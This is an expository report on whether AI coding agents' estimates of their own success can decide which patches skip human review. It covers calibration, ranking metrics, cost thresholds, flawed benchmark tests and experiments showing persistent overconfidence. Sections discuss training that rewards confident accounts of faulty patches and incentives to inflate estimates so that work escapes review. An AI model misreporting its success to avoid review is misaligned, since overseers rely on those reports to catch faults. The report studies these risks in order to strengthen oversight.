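# AI software agents' estimates of their own success as an oversight signal

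## What a self-estimate of success is and how an overseer would use it

An AI software agent is a language model that uses tools to read and edit a program's files and run commands. It produces a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The same model can also estimate the probability that the patch is correct. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to make Open Library, an online book catalogue, return a missing identifier in its search results. The agent's patch added one name to the list of fields that the program fetches by default. A fresh run of the same model was then given the patch to assess. Its output described the patch as following the pattern of similar fields and put the chance that it was correct at 85%. Someone must now decide whether to read the patch before it goes into the product.

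A self-estimate, such as the 85% here, is a probability, stated by an agent or another instance of the same model, that a task will be or has been done correctly. A review of this kind cost about $0.23 per patch in the experiment. If the estimates were reliable, a team could accept patches with high estimates without reading them and spend its time on the others. Here that policy would have accepted a patch that failed. A separate review traced the probable cause to another function, which left the new field out of the response. This one failure is little evidence that the estimates are unreliable, since patches with an 85% chance of success should fail about one time in seven. Judging their reliability requires results from many patches.

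### How an agent works, and when to ask it

A software agent usually works in a loop. *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI's page on a widely used coding benchmark, describes a version in which the model receives a description of a fault and access to the repository, which stores the project's files. The model takes one action, such as a search or an edit, sees the output, and takes the next. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) formalizes this loop. At step t, the agent maps the history so far, h_t, to an action a_t. The environment executes the action and returns an observation o_t and a new state. The trajectory is the full record of this exchange up to the last step.

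An overseer can ask for an estimate at any point in a task, and Kaddour and colleagues did so before, during and after the work. Before the work, the estimating run had the task description and a read-only copy of the repository; it could search the code but not execute it. If this estimate were low, the overseer could give the task to a person before paying for an attempt by the agent. The researchers asked again at 25%, 50% and 75% of the agent's steps, when the estimating run had the partial trajectory. If estimates reliably fell during runs that ended in failure, the overseer could respond to a drop by stopping the run early or calling in a developer. After the work, the estimating run had the finished patch, already applied to the repository, and the overseer could use the estimate to decide whether to accept the patch.

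The harm from a mistaken estimate depends on when the agent makes it. An estimate that is too high before the work starts wastes a run, but a review can still catch the fault. If the overseer relies on the estimate made after the work instead of a review, a mistaken 85% can let faulty work into the product.

The "self" in self-estimate refers to the model, so the estimate need not come from the run that did the task. The working agent carries out the task and can state its odds of success with the whole trajectory in its context. A reviewing instance is a fresh run of the same model that judges the task or the patch without having done the work, as in the Open Library case. The two have different information, so there is no reason to assume that their estimates are equally good.

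### Scoring the estimates

The ten patches below are invented. Each has a self-estimate and an outcome.

| Patch | Self-estimate | Correct? | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | no | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.9 | no | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.8 | yes | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.8 | no | 0.64 |
| 7 | 0.8 | no | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.8 | no | 0.64 |
| 9 | 0.4 | yes | 0.36 |
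| 10 | 0.4 | no | 0.16 |

The base rate is the share of tasks the agent completes correctly, here 0.40. The agent's mean self-estimate is 0.76. Its overconfidence is the mean self-estimate minus the base rate, or 0.36.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies of success. Half of the patches at 0.9 are correct, as are a quarter of those at 0.8 and half of those at 0.4, so the gaps are 0.40, 0.55 and 0.10. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps, weighted by the number of patches: (4 × 0.40 + 4 × 0.55 + 2 × 0.10) / 10 = 0.40. The ECE is larger than the overconfidence because overconfidence averages signed gaps, so the two estimates of 0.4, which were too low, offset part of the excess in the others. Real estimates take many values, so researchers first group similar ones into bins.

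Discrimination, a separate property, is how well the estimates rank successes above failures. The standard measure is the AUROC, the chance that a random success received a higher estimate than a random failure, with ties counted as half. Four successes and six failures make 24 pairs. The success has the higher estimate in 9 pairs, the two are tied in 8, and the failure has the higher estimate in 7. The AUROC is (9 + 4) / 24 = 0.54, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

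The Brier score combines both properties. It is the mean of the last column, 4.12 / 10 = 0.41, and lower is better. An overseer who ignored the agent and assigned every patch a 0.4 probability of success would score 0.24.

Estimates can improve on some of these measures without helping an overseer choose which patches to review. Subtracting 0.36 from every estimate in the table removes the overconfidence and lowers the ECE from 0.40 to 0.18 and the Brier score to 0.28, but the AUROC stays at 0.54 because the order of the patches has not changed. Assigning 0.4 to every patch reduces the ECE to zero but gives the overseer no way to tell which patch to read. An overseer with a record of past outcomes can correct the average estimate, but needs discrimination to choose between patches.

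### From single answers to long tasks

The idea of asking a model about its own success predates software agents of this kind. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied it in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), using models of up to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and short programs. They had the models estimate two probabilities. P(True) is the probability that a given answer is correct. To measure it, the researchers asked the model whether an answer it had produced was true or false, and took the probability it assigned to "true". P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it proposes any answer. To teach the model to estimate P(IK), the researchers sampled 30 answers to each question and trained an additional output to predict the share that were right.

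P(IK) worked well on familiar tasks but generalized only partly to new ones. After training on trivia questions, it reached an AUROC of 0.86 on held-out trivia questions but 0.69 on Python functions, and its calibration on new kinds of task was often poor. Including such functions in training raised the Python figure to 0.88. Kadavath and colleagues took these estimates from the model's numerical outputs. They also tried having the model state its confidence in words, but saw no major gains in early experiments and continued with the numerical outputs. Kaddour and colleagues, who extended P(IK) to agents as P(IS), "probability that I succeed", asked the agent to state a number between 0 and 100.

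Estimating whether a patch will work is different from estimating whether a trivia answer is right, because a patch comes at the end of many searches, edits and commands, some of which depend on tools the model does not control. Confidence in each step does not determine how confident the agent should be in the result. Suppose an agent takes twenty steps, each step is right in 95% of runs, and the agent states 95% confidence every time, so that each estimate is perfectly calibrated. If errors are independent, about 36% of runs contain no error. If all the errors occur in the same runs, 95% of runs contain no error. If every run contains exactly one error, no run is free of errors. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point with a different counterexample and reports that errors at different steps were coupled in traces from four models.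 An agent may also undo a bad edit after a failed test, so an error along the way does not always make the result wrong. A self-estimate of success has to account for all of this, and good calibration on single questions is weak evidence that it will.

### What counts as correct

Every figure above depends on deciding whether each patch is correct. This is usually done with tests hidden from the agent, which run on its patch after it has finished. SWE-bench, released in 2023, established this method with 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. As OpenAI explains in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each task starts from a bug that the project's developers had already fixed. Some tests fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. Others pass both before and after the fix, and check that the patch has not broken the rest of the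 program. A patch must pass all the tests to count as correct.

Work on self-estimates often uses two later versions. SWE-bench Verified (2024) is a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 of the originals. The harder *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public, from 41 repositories. Its reference solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. The best model in the paper's evaluation solved 43.6% of the public tasks. Kaddour and colleagues drew their 100 tasks from this benchmark, and their agents had base rates between 22% and 35%.

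Hidden tests cover only some of the ways a program can go wrong, so some faulty patches pass them. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an adversarial auditor wrote new tests for patches that had passed all their tests in SWE-bench Verified, and counted a new test only if the patch failed it and the developers' solution passed. These tests overturned 26.8% of the patches. That figure probably overstates the share of real faults, because a patch can differ from the developers' solution and still be acceptable. It is often hard to judge whether such a patch is correct. In PatchDiff, an earlier audit cited in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), researchers inspected 77 patches that behaved differently from the reference solution. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not settle the other 51.

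Software maintainers apply a stricter standard than tests do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written contributions as they would in their normal work. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written the code. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already adopted and accepted only 68% of them, which suggests how much such judgments vary. METR scaled its results to that baseline. After this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests, and the overall acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score.

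Some of these rejections concerned style or the project's conventions, which an overseer may not want to call errors. In others, the patch did not resolve the issue or broke other code. The study shows that passing the hidden tests and being acceptable to a maintainer are different events with different base rates. It does not show what the agents could achieve with feedback, because they had one attempt and could not respond to comments. If maintainers rejected two of the four correct patches in the table above, the base rate would drop to 0.20 and overconfidence would rise from 0.36 to 0.56, even though the estimates stayed the same.

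Tests also sometimes reject good work. OpenAI audited 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Most often the tests demanded a particular implementation. In one task they imported a function by a name that the task description never mentioned, so valid solutions failed on the import. Other tests checked for behaviour that the task had not asked for. The 59.4% does not describe the whole benchmark, because the audit covered tasks that a strong model kept failing, where defective tests are more likely. The flawed tasks, about 82 in all, make up 16% of the benchmark's 500. METR checked a small set of patches that had failed the tests and found valid ones for only 1 of 27 issues.

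The same audit found that all the frontier models OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks. High confidence on such a task may reflect recall of a published solution, and an overseer cannot count on such recall when the agent writes new code.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation later in the year. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. A review by software agents and a researcher put the share at 27.4%, and a panel of engineers put it at 34.1%. Some of these tasks have tests that are too strict or prompts that omit or misstate what the tests require. Others have tests that check too little, so an incomplete patch can pass.

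A test that wrongly fails a good patch makes a justified estimate of 90% look overconfident, and a test that wrongly passes a bad patch hides a real mistake. Either error can also distort the ranking. If patch 3 in the table were actually correct, overconfidence would be 0.26 instead of 0.36, and the AUROC would be 0.66 instead of 0.54. One label has this much effect only because there are ten patches. It would have much less effect in a sample of a hundred, but if three in ten tasks are defective, more than one label is likely to be wrong.

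## How informative an estimate must be before it can replace a review

Suppose that a review costs R and catches every error, and that L is the extra cost of finding an error later instead. L excludes the repair itself, which someone has to make either way. If a patch is correct with probability p, accepting it unreviewed has an expected cost of (1 − p)L, while reviewing it costs R. Accepting is therefore cheaper when p exceeds 1 − R/L. If L is ten times R, the overseer should accept a patch without review only if it is more than 90% likely to be correct.

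*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same threshold for language models that either act on a prediction or pass the decision to a person. It proves that this is the only threshold that minimizes expected cost if the estimates are perfectly calibrated and the person is always right. Real reviewers miss some errors, and if a review catches only a share k of the errors, the threshold becomes 1 − R/(kL). A reviewer who finds half the errors lowers it from 0.9 to 0.8, because a weaker review prevents less loss.

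The ratio of the cost of a review to the cost of an undetected error differs widely between kinds of work. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) estimated it for content moderation. They based the cost of a review on reviewers' time and pay, and the cost of an error on the customers a company would lose. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an undetected error, so the threshold described above would be only 0.36. A software team would have to make its own estimate, and probably more than one, since a fault in a payment system costs more than a fault in a help page.

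The threshold applies to the true probability, which the overseer does not see. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also show that when every estimate is too high by the same amount, the effective threshold drops by that amount and the expected cost rises with the size of the bias. For example, if an agent overstates each probability by 0.2, a patch with a stated probability of 0.9 has a true probability of 0.7. When L = 10R, accepting that patch without review has an expected cost of 3R, compared with R for reviewing it.

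### Accepting some patches and reviewing the rest

Machine-learning researchers call this arrangement selective prediction. The system acts on outputs whose confidence score reaches a cut-off and passes the rest to someone else. C. K. Chow analysed the idea for character recognition in 1957. Coverage is the share of outputs the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those it accepts. Raising the cut-off lowers coverage and, if higher scores go with fewer errors, also lowers risk. A risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every possible cut-off.

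The ten invented patches from the previous section give three points on a curve of selective risk against coverage. With a cut-off of 0.9, the overseer accepts four patches, two of them wrong, so coverage is 40% and risk is 50%. A cut-off of 0.8 raises coverage to 80% and risk to 62.5%. Accepting everything gives a risk of 60%. The best possible curve comes from ranking every success ahead of every failure. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) uses this perfect ordering as its benchmark. With it, risk is zero until coverage reaches the base rate of 40%, and climbs to 50% at a coverage of 80%. The gap between the two curves measures how much risk the imperfect ranking adds at a given coverage.

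Selective risk is easy to misuse when setting a cut-off because it is an average over all accepted patches. Suppose a wrong patch costs ten times as much as a review (L = 10R). If 10% of the accepted patches are wrong, each one costs 0.1 × 10R = R on average, the same as reviewing it, so skipping review saves nothing. The overseer saves the most by accepting patches in order from most to least likely to be correct, and stopping when the next patch's chance of being correct falls below 90%. The accepted patches will then be more than 90% correct on average.

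The total cost is easier to see using generalized risk, which Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) propose in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. It is the share of all outputs that the system accepts and gets wrong. At the 0.9 cut-off it is 20% for the ten patches, so undetected errors cost 0.2 × 10R = 2R per patch. The six reviews add another 0.6R per patch. The total is 2.6R per patch, whereas reviewing everything would have cost R.

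### Why calibration is not enough

As the previous section showed, an agent that estimates every patch's chance of success at its overall success rate, or base rate, has an ECE near zero but does not help the overseer choose between patches. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) points out that the Brier score of such a constant estimate is p(1 − p), where p is the base rate. The score is 0.23 at a base rate of 35% and 0.16 at 80%, so it can improve just because the agent gets better at coding.

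A summary rating based on the Brier score can be high even when an agent's estimates can't tell good work from bad. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) rates an agent's predictability as one minus its Brier score and presents its reliability metrics as independent of accuracy. On that scale, an agent that always reports its average success rate would score 0.77 if that rate were 35% and 0.84 if it were 80%. The paper also includes AUROC, which would show that the estimates are uninformative in both cases, but leaves it out of the combined predictability score.

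Overconfidence can disappear just because a model succeeds more often. Suppose a model answers 75% whatever the task. If it succeeds on 35% of tasks, it is overconfident by 40 percentage points. If a later version gives the same answer but succeeds on 75% of tasks, its overconfidence is zero. The AUROC is 0.5 in both cases, because a constant estimate can't distinguish successes from failures. A decline in overconfidence from one generation of models to the next may therefore reflect better coding and no improvement in self-assessment.

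A standard decomposition of the Brier score, which Lin and colleagues describe, separates the two effects. The score equals the calibration error, minus a term called resolution, plus p(1 − p), where p is the base rate. Resolution measures how far the success rates of patches with different estimates spread around the base rate. For the ten patches the sum is 0.187 − 0.015 + 0.240 = 0.412. Most of the avoidable loss comes from poor calibration, which the overseer can remove once the outcomes are known by replacing each estimate with the success rate of the patches that received it. The estimates of 0.9 then become 0.5, those of 0.8 become 0.25 and those of 0.4 become 0.5, all well below the threshold of 0.9.

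In practice, recalibration usually applies an increasing function to the estimates, so that a higher stated probability never becomes a lower corrected one. Like subtracting 0.36 in the previous section, this leaves the AUROC unchanged as long as different estimates stay different. Rabanser and Papernot show that a selective prediction system then accepts the same outputs as before at any given coverage, with the same accuracy. Grouping estimates into bins can do harm, because all patches in a bin get the same value and the overseer can no longer tell which had higher estimates.

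Rabanser and Papernot tested this with image classifiers. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides a model's raw scores by a constant, improved calibration but left the distance from the perfect ordering largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks, which can reorder the images, reduced that distance the most.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) examined 554 placements that OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 made in a collaborative task. The model's token probabilities implied a mean confidence of 97%, but only 53% of the placements were correct. Temperature scaling cut the overconfidence from 0.438 to −0.003. The AUROC went from 0.644 to 0.623, a difference within sampling error. Temperature scaling can change the AUROC because it acts on the scores of all the options together and so can slightly reorder the final probabilities. The Brier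 score fell from 0.439 to 0.271, still worse than the 0.249 that a constant estimate of 53% would score.

Recalibration is still worth doing. Without it, a stated 0.9 may correspond to a true success rate of 0.6, and the overseer will accept the wrong patches. Recalibration lets the overseer set the acceptance threshold correctly, but if the estimates rank patches poorly, there may be no patches above that threshold.

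### What a given AUROC is worth

The saving depends on both the AUROC and the base rate. The figures below come from this report's own calculations for an idealized case, not from experiments. The calculations assume that confidence scores are normally distributed for both failed and correct patches, with the same variance but a higher mean for correct patches. They also assume that the overseer knows both distributions and the base rate, and can therefore convert each score into the true probability of success, which amounts to perfect recalibration.

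If the two means are d standard deviations apart, the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. An AUROC of 0.58 corresponds to d = 0.29, and one of 0.85 to d = 1.47. Let x be a patch's score, measured in standard deviations above the mean for failures. By Bayes' theorem, the log odds that the patch is correct are

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p)) + dx − d²/2,

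where p is again the base rate. A success probability of 0.9 means log odds of ln 9, or 2.20. With a base rate of 35% and an AUROC of 0.85, a score must exceed 2.65 to get there. About 11.7% of the correct patches and 0.4% of the faulty ones do. Weighted by the base rate, that is 0.35 × 0.117 + 0.65 × 0.004, or about 4% of all patches.

| Base rate | AUROC | Correct among the most confident fifth | Patches that can skip review (threshold 0.9) | Saving compared with reviewing everything (L = 10R) |
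|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.58 | 44% | practically none | none |
| 35% | 0.85 | 81% | 4% | 2% |
| 80% | 0.58 | 86% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 0.85 | 98% | 48% | 28% |

The 35% base rate matches the top of the range for the agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested. At that rate, even a good ranking saves almost nothing. The most confident fifth of patches is 81% correct, more than twice the base rate, but accepting that fifth unreviewed would cost 1.9R per patch. At a base rate of 80%, the same AUROC would allow nearly half the patches to be accepted without review. If the AUROC is 0.58 at that higher base rate, the most confident fifth is 86% correct, mostly because of the base rate, and accepting it unreviewed still costs more than reviewing it.

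These figures depend heavily on the assumed costs. If an undetected error costs only twice as much as a review, the threshold drops to 0.5. At a base rate of 35%, estimates with an AUROC of 0.85 then let about 30% of patches skip review, while estimates with an AUROC of 0.58 let about 1% skip it. If an error costs a hundred times as much as a review, the threshold rises to 0.99, and the share in the last row falls from 48% to about 6%.

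How many patches can skip review depends on the distribution of the estimates as well as their AUROC, because the AUROC averages over the whole ranking while the overseer acts only on the top of it. Suppose an agent gives one of two answers, "high" or "low", and 35% of its patches are correct. If it answers "high" for 70% of its correct patches and none of its faulty ones, the AUROC is 0.85, and the overseer can safely accept every "high" patch, about a quarter of the total. If it answers "high" for 90% of the correct patches and 20% of the faulty ones, the AUROC is still 0.85, but only 71% of the "high" patches are correct, so all of them still need review. An overseer therefore needs to know both the AUROC and the error rate among the patches with the highest estimates.

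### What can produce a good AUROC

Agents can have the same AUROC for different reasons. An agent may give higher estimates on easy tasks than on hard ones, or higher estimates to good attempts than to bad attempts at the same task. If the agent states an estimate at every step, the AUROC may also reflect how far along each run was.

Hathidara separates these effects with four measures. In the experiments, an agent attempts each task several times and states at each step how likely the whole attempt is to succeed. Hathidara then labels each step with the outcome of its attempt. The four measures are all AUROCs but differ in which steps they compare.

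| Measure | Comparison | What can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Any step of a successful attempt with any step of a failed one | Task difficulty, quality of the attempt, position in the run |
| Between-task | The same, after replacing each estimate with the mean for its task | Task difficulty |
| Within-task | Steps of successful and failed attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks | Quality of the attempt, position in the run |
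| Depth-matched within-task | Steps with the same number, in attempts at the same task | Quality of the attempt |

The two within-task measures can use only tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed, so they often cover few tasks and have wide margins of error.

An invented example shows how far the measures can diverge. An agent attempts an easy task four times and succeeds three times, and attempts a hard task four times and succeeds once. It estimates its chance of success at 0.8 for every attempt at the easy task and 0.3 for every attempt at the hard one. Pairing each success with each failure gives 16 pairs. The success has the higher estimate in 9 pairs, the failure has the higher estimate in 1, and the two tie in 6. Counting each tie as half, the pooled AUROC is (9 + 3) / 16 = 0.75. The between-task AUROC is also 0.75. The within-task AUROC is 0.5, because the agent gives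 successes and failures at the same task the same estimate.

Whether an estimate must do more than rank tasks by difficulty depends on the decision. An overseer can use such a ranking to decide which tasks to give to a person. It also helps with the review of finished patches when each task has one patch, because a patch for an easy task is more likely to be correct. But the overseer may be able to get the same ranking more easily, for instance from the size of the change, and the ranking loses its value if the new tasks are all about equally hard. To choose the best of several patches for one task, or to notice that a particular run has gone wrong, the overseer needs an estimate that can distinguish good attempts from bad ones at the same task, which an experiment with one attempt per task cannot measure.

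The position of a step can mislead even more. Where failed runs last longer than successful ones, most late steps come from failed runs, so a score that simply falls as the step number rises will separate successes from failures well. Hathidara computed such a score for an untrained agent in ALFWorld, a text-based environment, and it had a pooled AUROC of 0.82, against 0.74 for the agent's stated confidence. Over the first three steps, the step number had no predictive value. Lin and colleagues require calibration at each checkpoint separately, because estimates that are too low early in a run can otherwise offset estimates that are too high later.

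### Two reasons to discount the agent's word

The discussion so far has treated the estimates as ordinary scores that might be good or bad. There are also reasons to expect errors when a model scores its own patch. These reasons explain how such errors could arise, but only experiments can show how large the effects are.

The misunderstanding that caused a bug can also hide it from the agent. In the Open Library example, the patch made sense to anyone who believed that the missing identifier was absent from the default list of fields. The cause was probably in another function, and an agent that had not looked there when writing the patch had no reason to doubt the result. A fresh run of the same model doesn't carry over the first run's reasoning, but it has the same training, so it may misread the task in the same way. Lin and colleagues raise the same concern about groups of agents, whose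 agreement may reflect correlated errors instead of independent support.

Even a small share of missed failures can keep an agent's estimates from meeting the threshold. Suppose an agent recognizes some of its failures perfectly but gives the rest the same estimate as all its successes. If 35% of its patches are correct overall, at least 90% of those that look good to it will be correct only if it misses fewer than about 6% of its failures. If 80% are correct overall, it can miss up to 44%. Recalibration does not help, because it cannot separate missed failures from successes with the same estimate.

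The other reason is that training may reward an agent for sounding successful. If the people or programs that grade its work rely partly on its closing report, a confident account of a faulty patch can get a higher reward than an honest one. If the reward depends only on whether the task succeeds, the stated probability does not affect it, so training does not directly encourage the agent to give an informative estimate. Hathidara found an AUROC of only 0.56 after training with such a reward. A developer can instead reward the estimate using the Brier score, whose expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (c − p)² for a stated probability c and a true probability p. This penalty is lowest when c = p, so the agent does best by reporting the true probability.

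Using the estimate to skip reviews could create an incentive to inflate it. If an overseer accepts every patch with an estimate above 90% without review, and the developer later trains the model on data that favour accepted patches, the training will also favour estimates above 90%. The overseer's record of how often such patches were correct would then describe the agent as it was before that training. If training raised all estimates equally, recalibration on new data could correct them, but if it pushed estimates towards 100% for successes and failures alike, they would also stop showing which patches were more likely to be correct.

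### How many outcomes to check

To find out how reliable an agent's high estimates are, an overseer has to check some of the patches that would have skipped review. Suppose the overseer sets a cut-off, checks a random sample of n patches with estimates above it, and finds no failures. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of finding none would be 0.95 to the power n, which falls below 5% at n = 59. About 60 checked patches without a failure therefore put the error rate below roughly 5% with 95% confidence. If one patch fails, the overseer needs a sample of 93 to reach the same bound. Showing that the error rate is below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 patches without a failure.

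These sample sizes are minimums, and a group that is good enough can easily fail the test. In the last row of the table above, the patches that can skip review are about 96% correct. A random sample of 60 from that group has only about an 8% chance of containing no failures. The overseer would usually need a larger sample that allows for a few failures, or a looser bound. A bound of 10% requires 29 patches without a failure, but when L = 10R, a group with a 10% failure rate only breaks even.

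Collecting the sample can also take a long time when few patches pass the threshold. At a base rate of 35% and an AUROC of 0.85, only 4% do, so the agent has to produce nearly 1,400 patches to get 60 that pass. At a base rate of 80%, it has to produce about 126.

The bound holds only if the overseer chooses the cut-off before looking at the sample. Someone who tries twenty cut-offs on the same patches and keeps the one with the fewest failures will probably underestimate the failure rate. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which applies selective prediction to the identification of molecules, uses an algorithm that takes a target error rate and a confidence level and returns a suitable cut-off. The paper then checks the error rate and coverage on held-out data. If the overseer uses hidden tests to judge the patches, the bound applies only to the rate at which patches fail those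 tests, not to faults that the tests miss.

A sample of reviewed patches also shows how informative the estimates are only for the agent and kind of work it came from. Rabanser and Papernot found that selective prediction fell further short of the perfect ordering as the data became less like the classifier's training data, for example when medical images came from a different hospital. A new model version or an unfamiliar codebase could likewise make a software agent's estimates less informative, so an overseer who skips reviews has to keep checking a random share of the accepted patches.

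## Experiments in which the working agent states its own odds

The most direct way to get a self-estimate is to ask the working agent. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested how well models predict their own success at writing code. The researchers asked for estimates before short tasks, then attached money to the estimates, and finally asked for a new estimate after every action on long tasks.

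### Estimates before short tasks

The short tasks were the 1,140 problems of BigCodeBench, a benchmark in which a model writes a Python function to match a description. The model first saw each problem with an instruction not to solve it, and replied with only a percentage, its estimated chance of success. Separately, it wrote the function, and the benchmark's tests determined whether it had succeeded. When asked for the estimate, the model was warned that it might have to solve the problem later and that a failure would be very costly, but it was not told to avoid overconfidence.

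Barkan and colleagues tested models from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families. They turned off extended reasoning in the models that had it, because a model could otherwise have solved a short problem in its hidden reasoning and then reported how it had done instead of forecasting it. The estimates may therefore be worse than those the models could give with time to think.

Every model overestimated its success rate. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, measured by the average score on four benchmarks. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. Since better coding alone can reduce overconfidence, it matters more whether a model gives higher odds to the tasks it solves than to those it fails, which is measured by AUROC. Most models did this better than chance. Most Claude models did it worse than several Llama and GPT models,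 but Claude was the only family in which AUROC appeared to rise with capability. Better coding alone is less likely to explain that rise than the fall in overconfidence.

### Estimates with money at stake

In the next experiment, a model played a software contractor. It received offers of BigCodeBench tasks one at a time. For each offer, it stated its likelihood of success, then accepted or declined. An accepted contract paid $1 if the code passed every test and cost $1 if it failed any. The model learned the result and its total profit before the next offer, and all earlier offers, decisions and results stayed in its context.

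To build the offers, Barkan and colleagues took the 271 tasks that every tested model had solved and the 193 that every model had failed. A series of nine offers, each either solvable or not, has 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns. The researchers used each pattern once and filled it with tasks drawn at random. GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after this set was built, so the researchers replaced the tasks that did not fit those two models. Half of all offers were solvable. A model that accepted everything or declined everything would break even on average, and a model with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per offer.

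The models differed widely in what they learned from the results. GPT 4.1 kept accepting about as many contracts as at the start, its mean estimate hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became somewhat less confident and much more selective. By the fifth offer it accepted about half the contracts, as a model with perfect foresight would, and its profits rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also earned much more by the ninth offer than at the first. More capable models did not always do better, since Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

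These gains came with little improvement in ranking. Between the first and ninth offers, the AUROC rose slightly for most models, fell for several smaller ones, and did not improve for Sonnet 3.5. A model can earn more with the same ranking by declining more contracts. Suppose 50 of 100 offers are solvable and a model's estimates have an AUROC of 0.70, with scores distributed normally as in the previous section's calculations. If the model accepts 95 contracts, it takes about 49 solvable ones and 46 others, and earns $3. If it accepts only the 50 it is most confident about, it takes about 32 solvable ones and 18 others, and earns $14. The ranking is the same in both cases, but a model that accepts nearly every contract makes little use of it. Perfect foresight would earn $50, and getting closer to that would require a better ranking.

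An overseer could achieve the same improvement without giving the model feedback, by requiring a higher estimate before the model may proceed. The experiment shows that some models make part of this correction themselves when they see their own failures. None made the full correction, since the models could not complete half of the tasks in each position, yet every model's mean estimate was still above 50% at the ninth offer.

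The decisions were reasonable given these inflated estimates. If success earns $1 and failure loses $1, a contractor who cares only about average profit should accept any contract with more than a 50% chance of success. A model that estimates its chance at 80% should therefore accept, but it will lose money on average when its true chance is below 50%.

Barkan and colleagues tested this consistency by grouping each model's decisions according to its profit at the time, from −$8 to $8. Within each group they looked for the cut-off that best separated the estimates for accepted contracts from those for declined ones. The cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all decisions. They also show how strongly a model avoided losses, because an agent whose estimate lies exactly at its cut-off should be indifferent between accepting and declining. If u(w) is the value that the model places on a total profit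 of w, and p is its cut-off at that profit, then

p · u(w + 1) + (1 − p) · u(w − 1) = u(w).

Setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 fixes the scale, and the equation then gives the other values in turn. For example, a cut-off of 0.7 at zero profit gives u(−1) = −0.7/0.3, or about −2.3, so the first dollar lost counts 2.3 times as much as the first dollar gained. In the experiment, every model preferred more profit to less and was risk-averse. This risk aversion is why acceptance could fall so much further than confidence. If the cut-off is high and many estimates lie just above it, a small drop in the estimates turns many acceptances into refusals.

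The test of rationality is easy to pass. A model wrote its estimate and its decision in the same line, so the decision could follow from the number. A model that accepts almost every contract also passes, because a very low cut-off predicts its choices. The instructions may have caused some of the risk aversion, since they told the model to decline contracts it was not confident about and to treat earlier failures as a sign of overconfidence.

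The experiment probably made ranking easier than it would be in practice, because it used only tasks that every model solves or every model fails and left out the 676 in between. Its payments also don't match the decision of whether to review a patch. They put the break-even point at 50%, but an overseer for whom an undetected error costs ten times as much as a review needs a break-even point of 90%.

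### Estimates after every action on long tasks

For long tasks, Barkan and colleagues used 499 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, which was rarely too few. After each call, it received a status update and estimated its chance of resolving the issue with the calls it had left. It gave a final estimate after submitting its patch. The instructions stressed calibration, warned that some tasks might be impossible for the agent, and said that the researchers would judge the accuracy of its estimates, not its success. Because a model cannot finish work of this length in its hidden reasoning, they could include models that reason before they act. They tested ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, counting GPT 5.1 with and without reasoning as two.

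Contrary to the experimenters' expectation, most models' estimates did not improve as the agent got to know its task. All ten models were overconfident, and every Claude Sonnet model became more so, on average, as it worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model at the tasks, became substantially less overconfident. After submission, when the agent had a whole run and a finished patch to go on, the AUROC was significantly higher than after the first tool call for only four of the ten models: GPT-4o, GPT 4.1, o1, and GPT 5.1 without reasoning. The models that reasoned did no better than the others, and sometimes worse, on both overconfidence and ranking.

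The Sonnet models' estimates became more informative in the early steps, as their AUROC rose, but it then fell below its initial value. Confidence rose quickly on tasks the models went on to solve and more slowly on tasks they went on to fail, which at first separated successes from failures. In the later steps, confidence on the failed tasks caught up enough to undo that separation. An overseer who waited for confidence to fall before stopping a bad run would often not have stopped it. Several Sonnet models, however, improved their ranking significantly when they reflected on the submitted patch, which suggests that asking about finished work can elicit information that the running estimates don't reflect.

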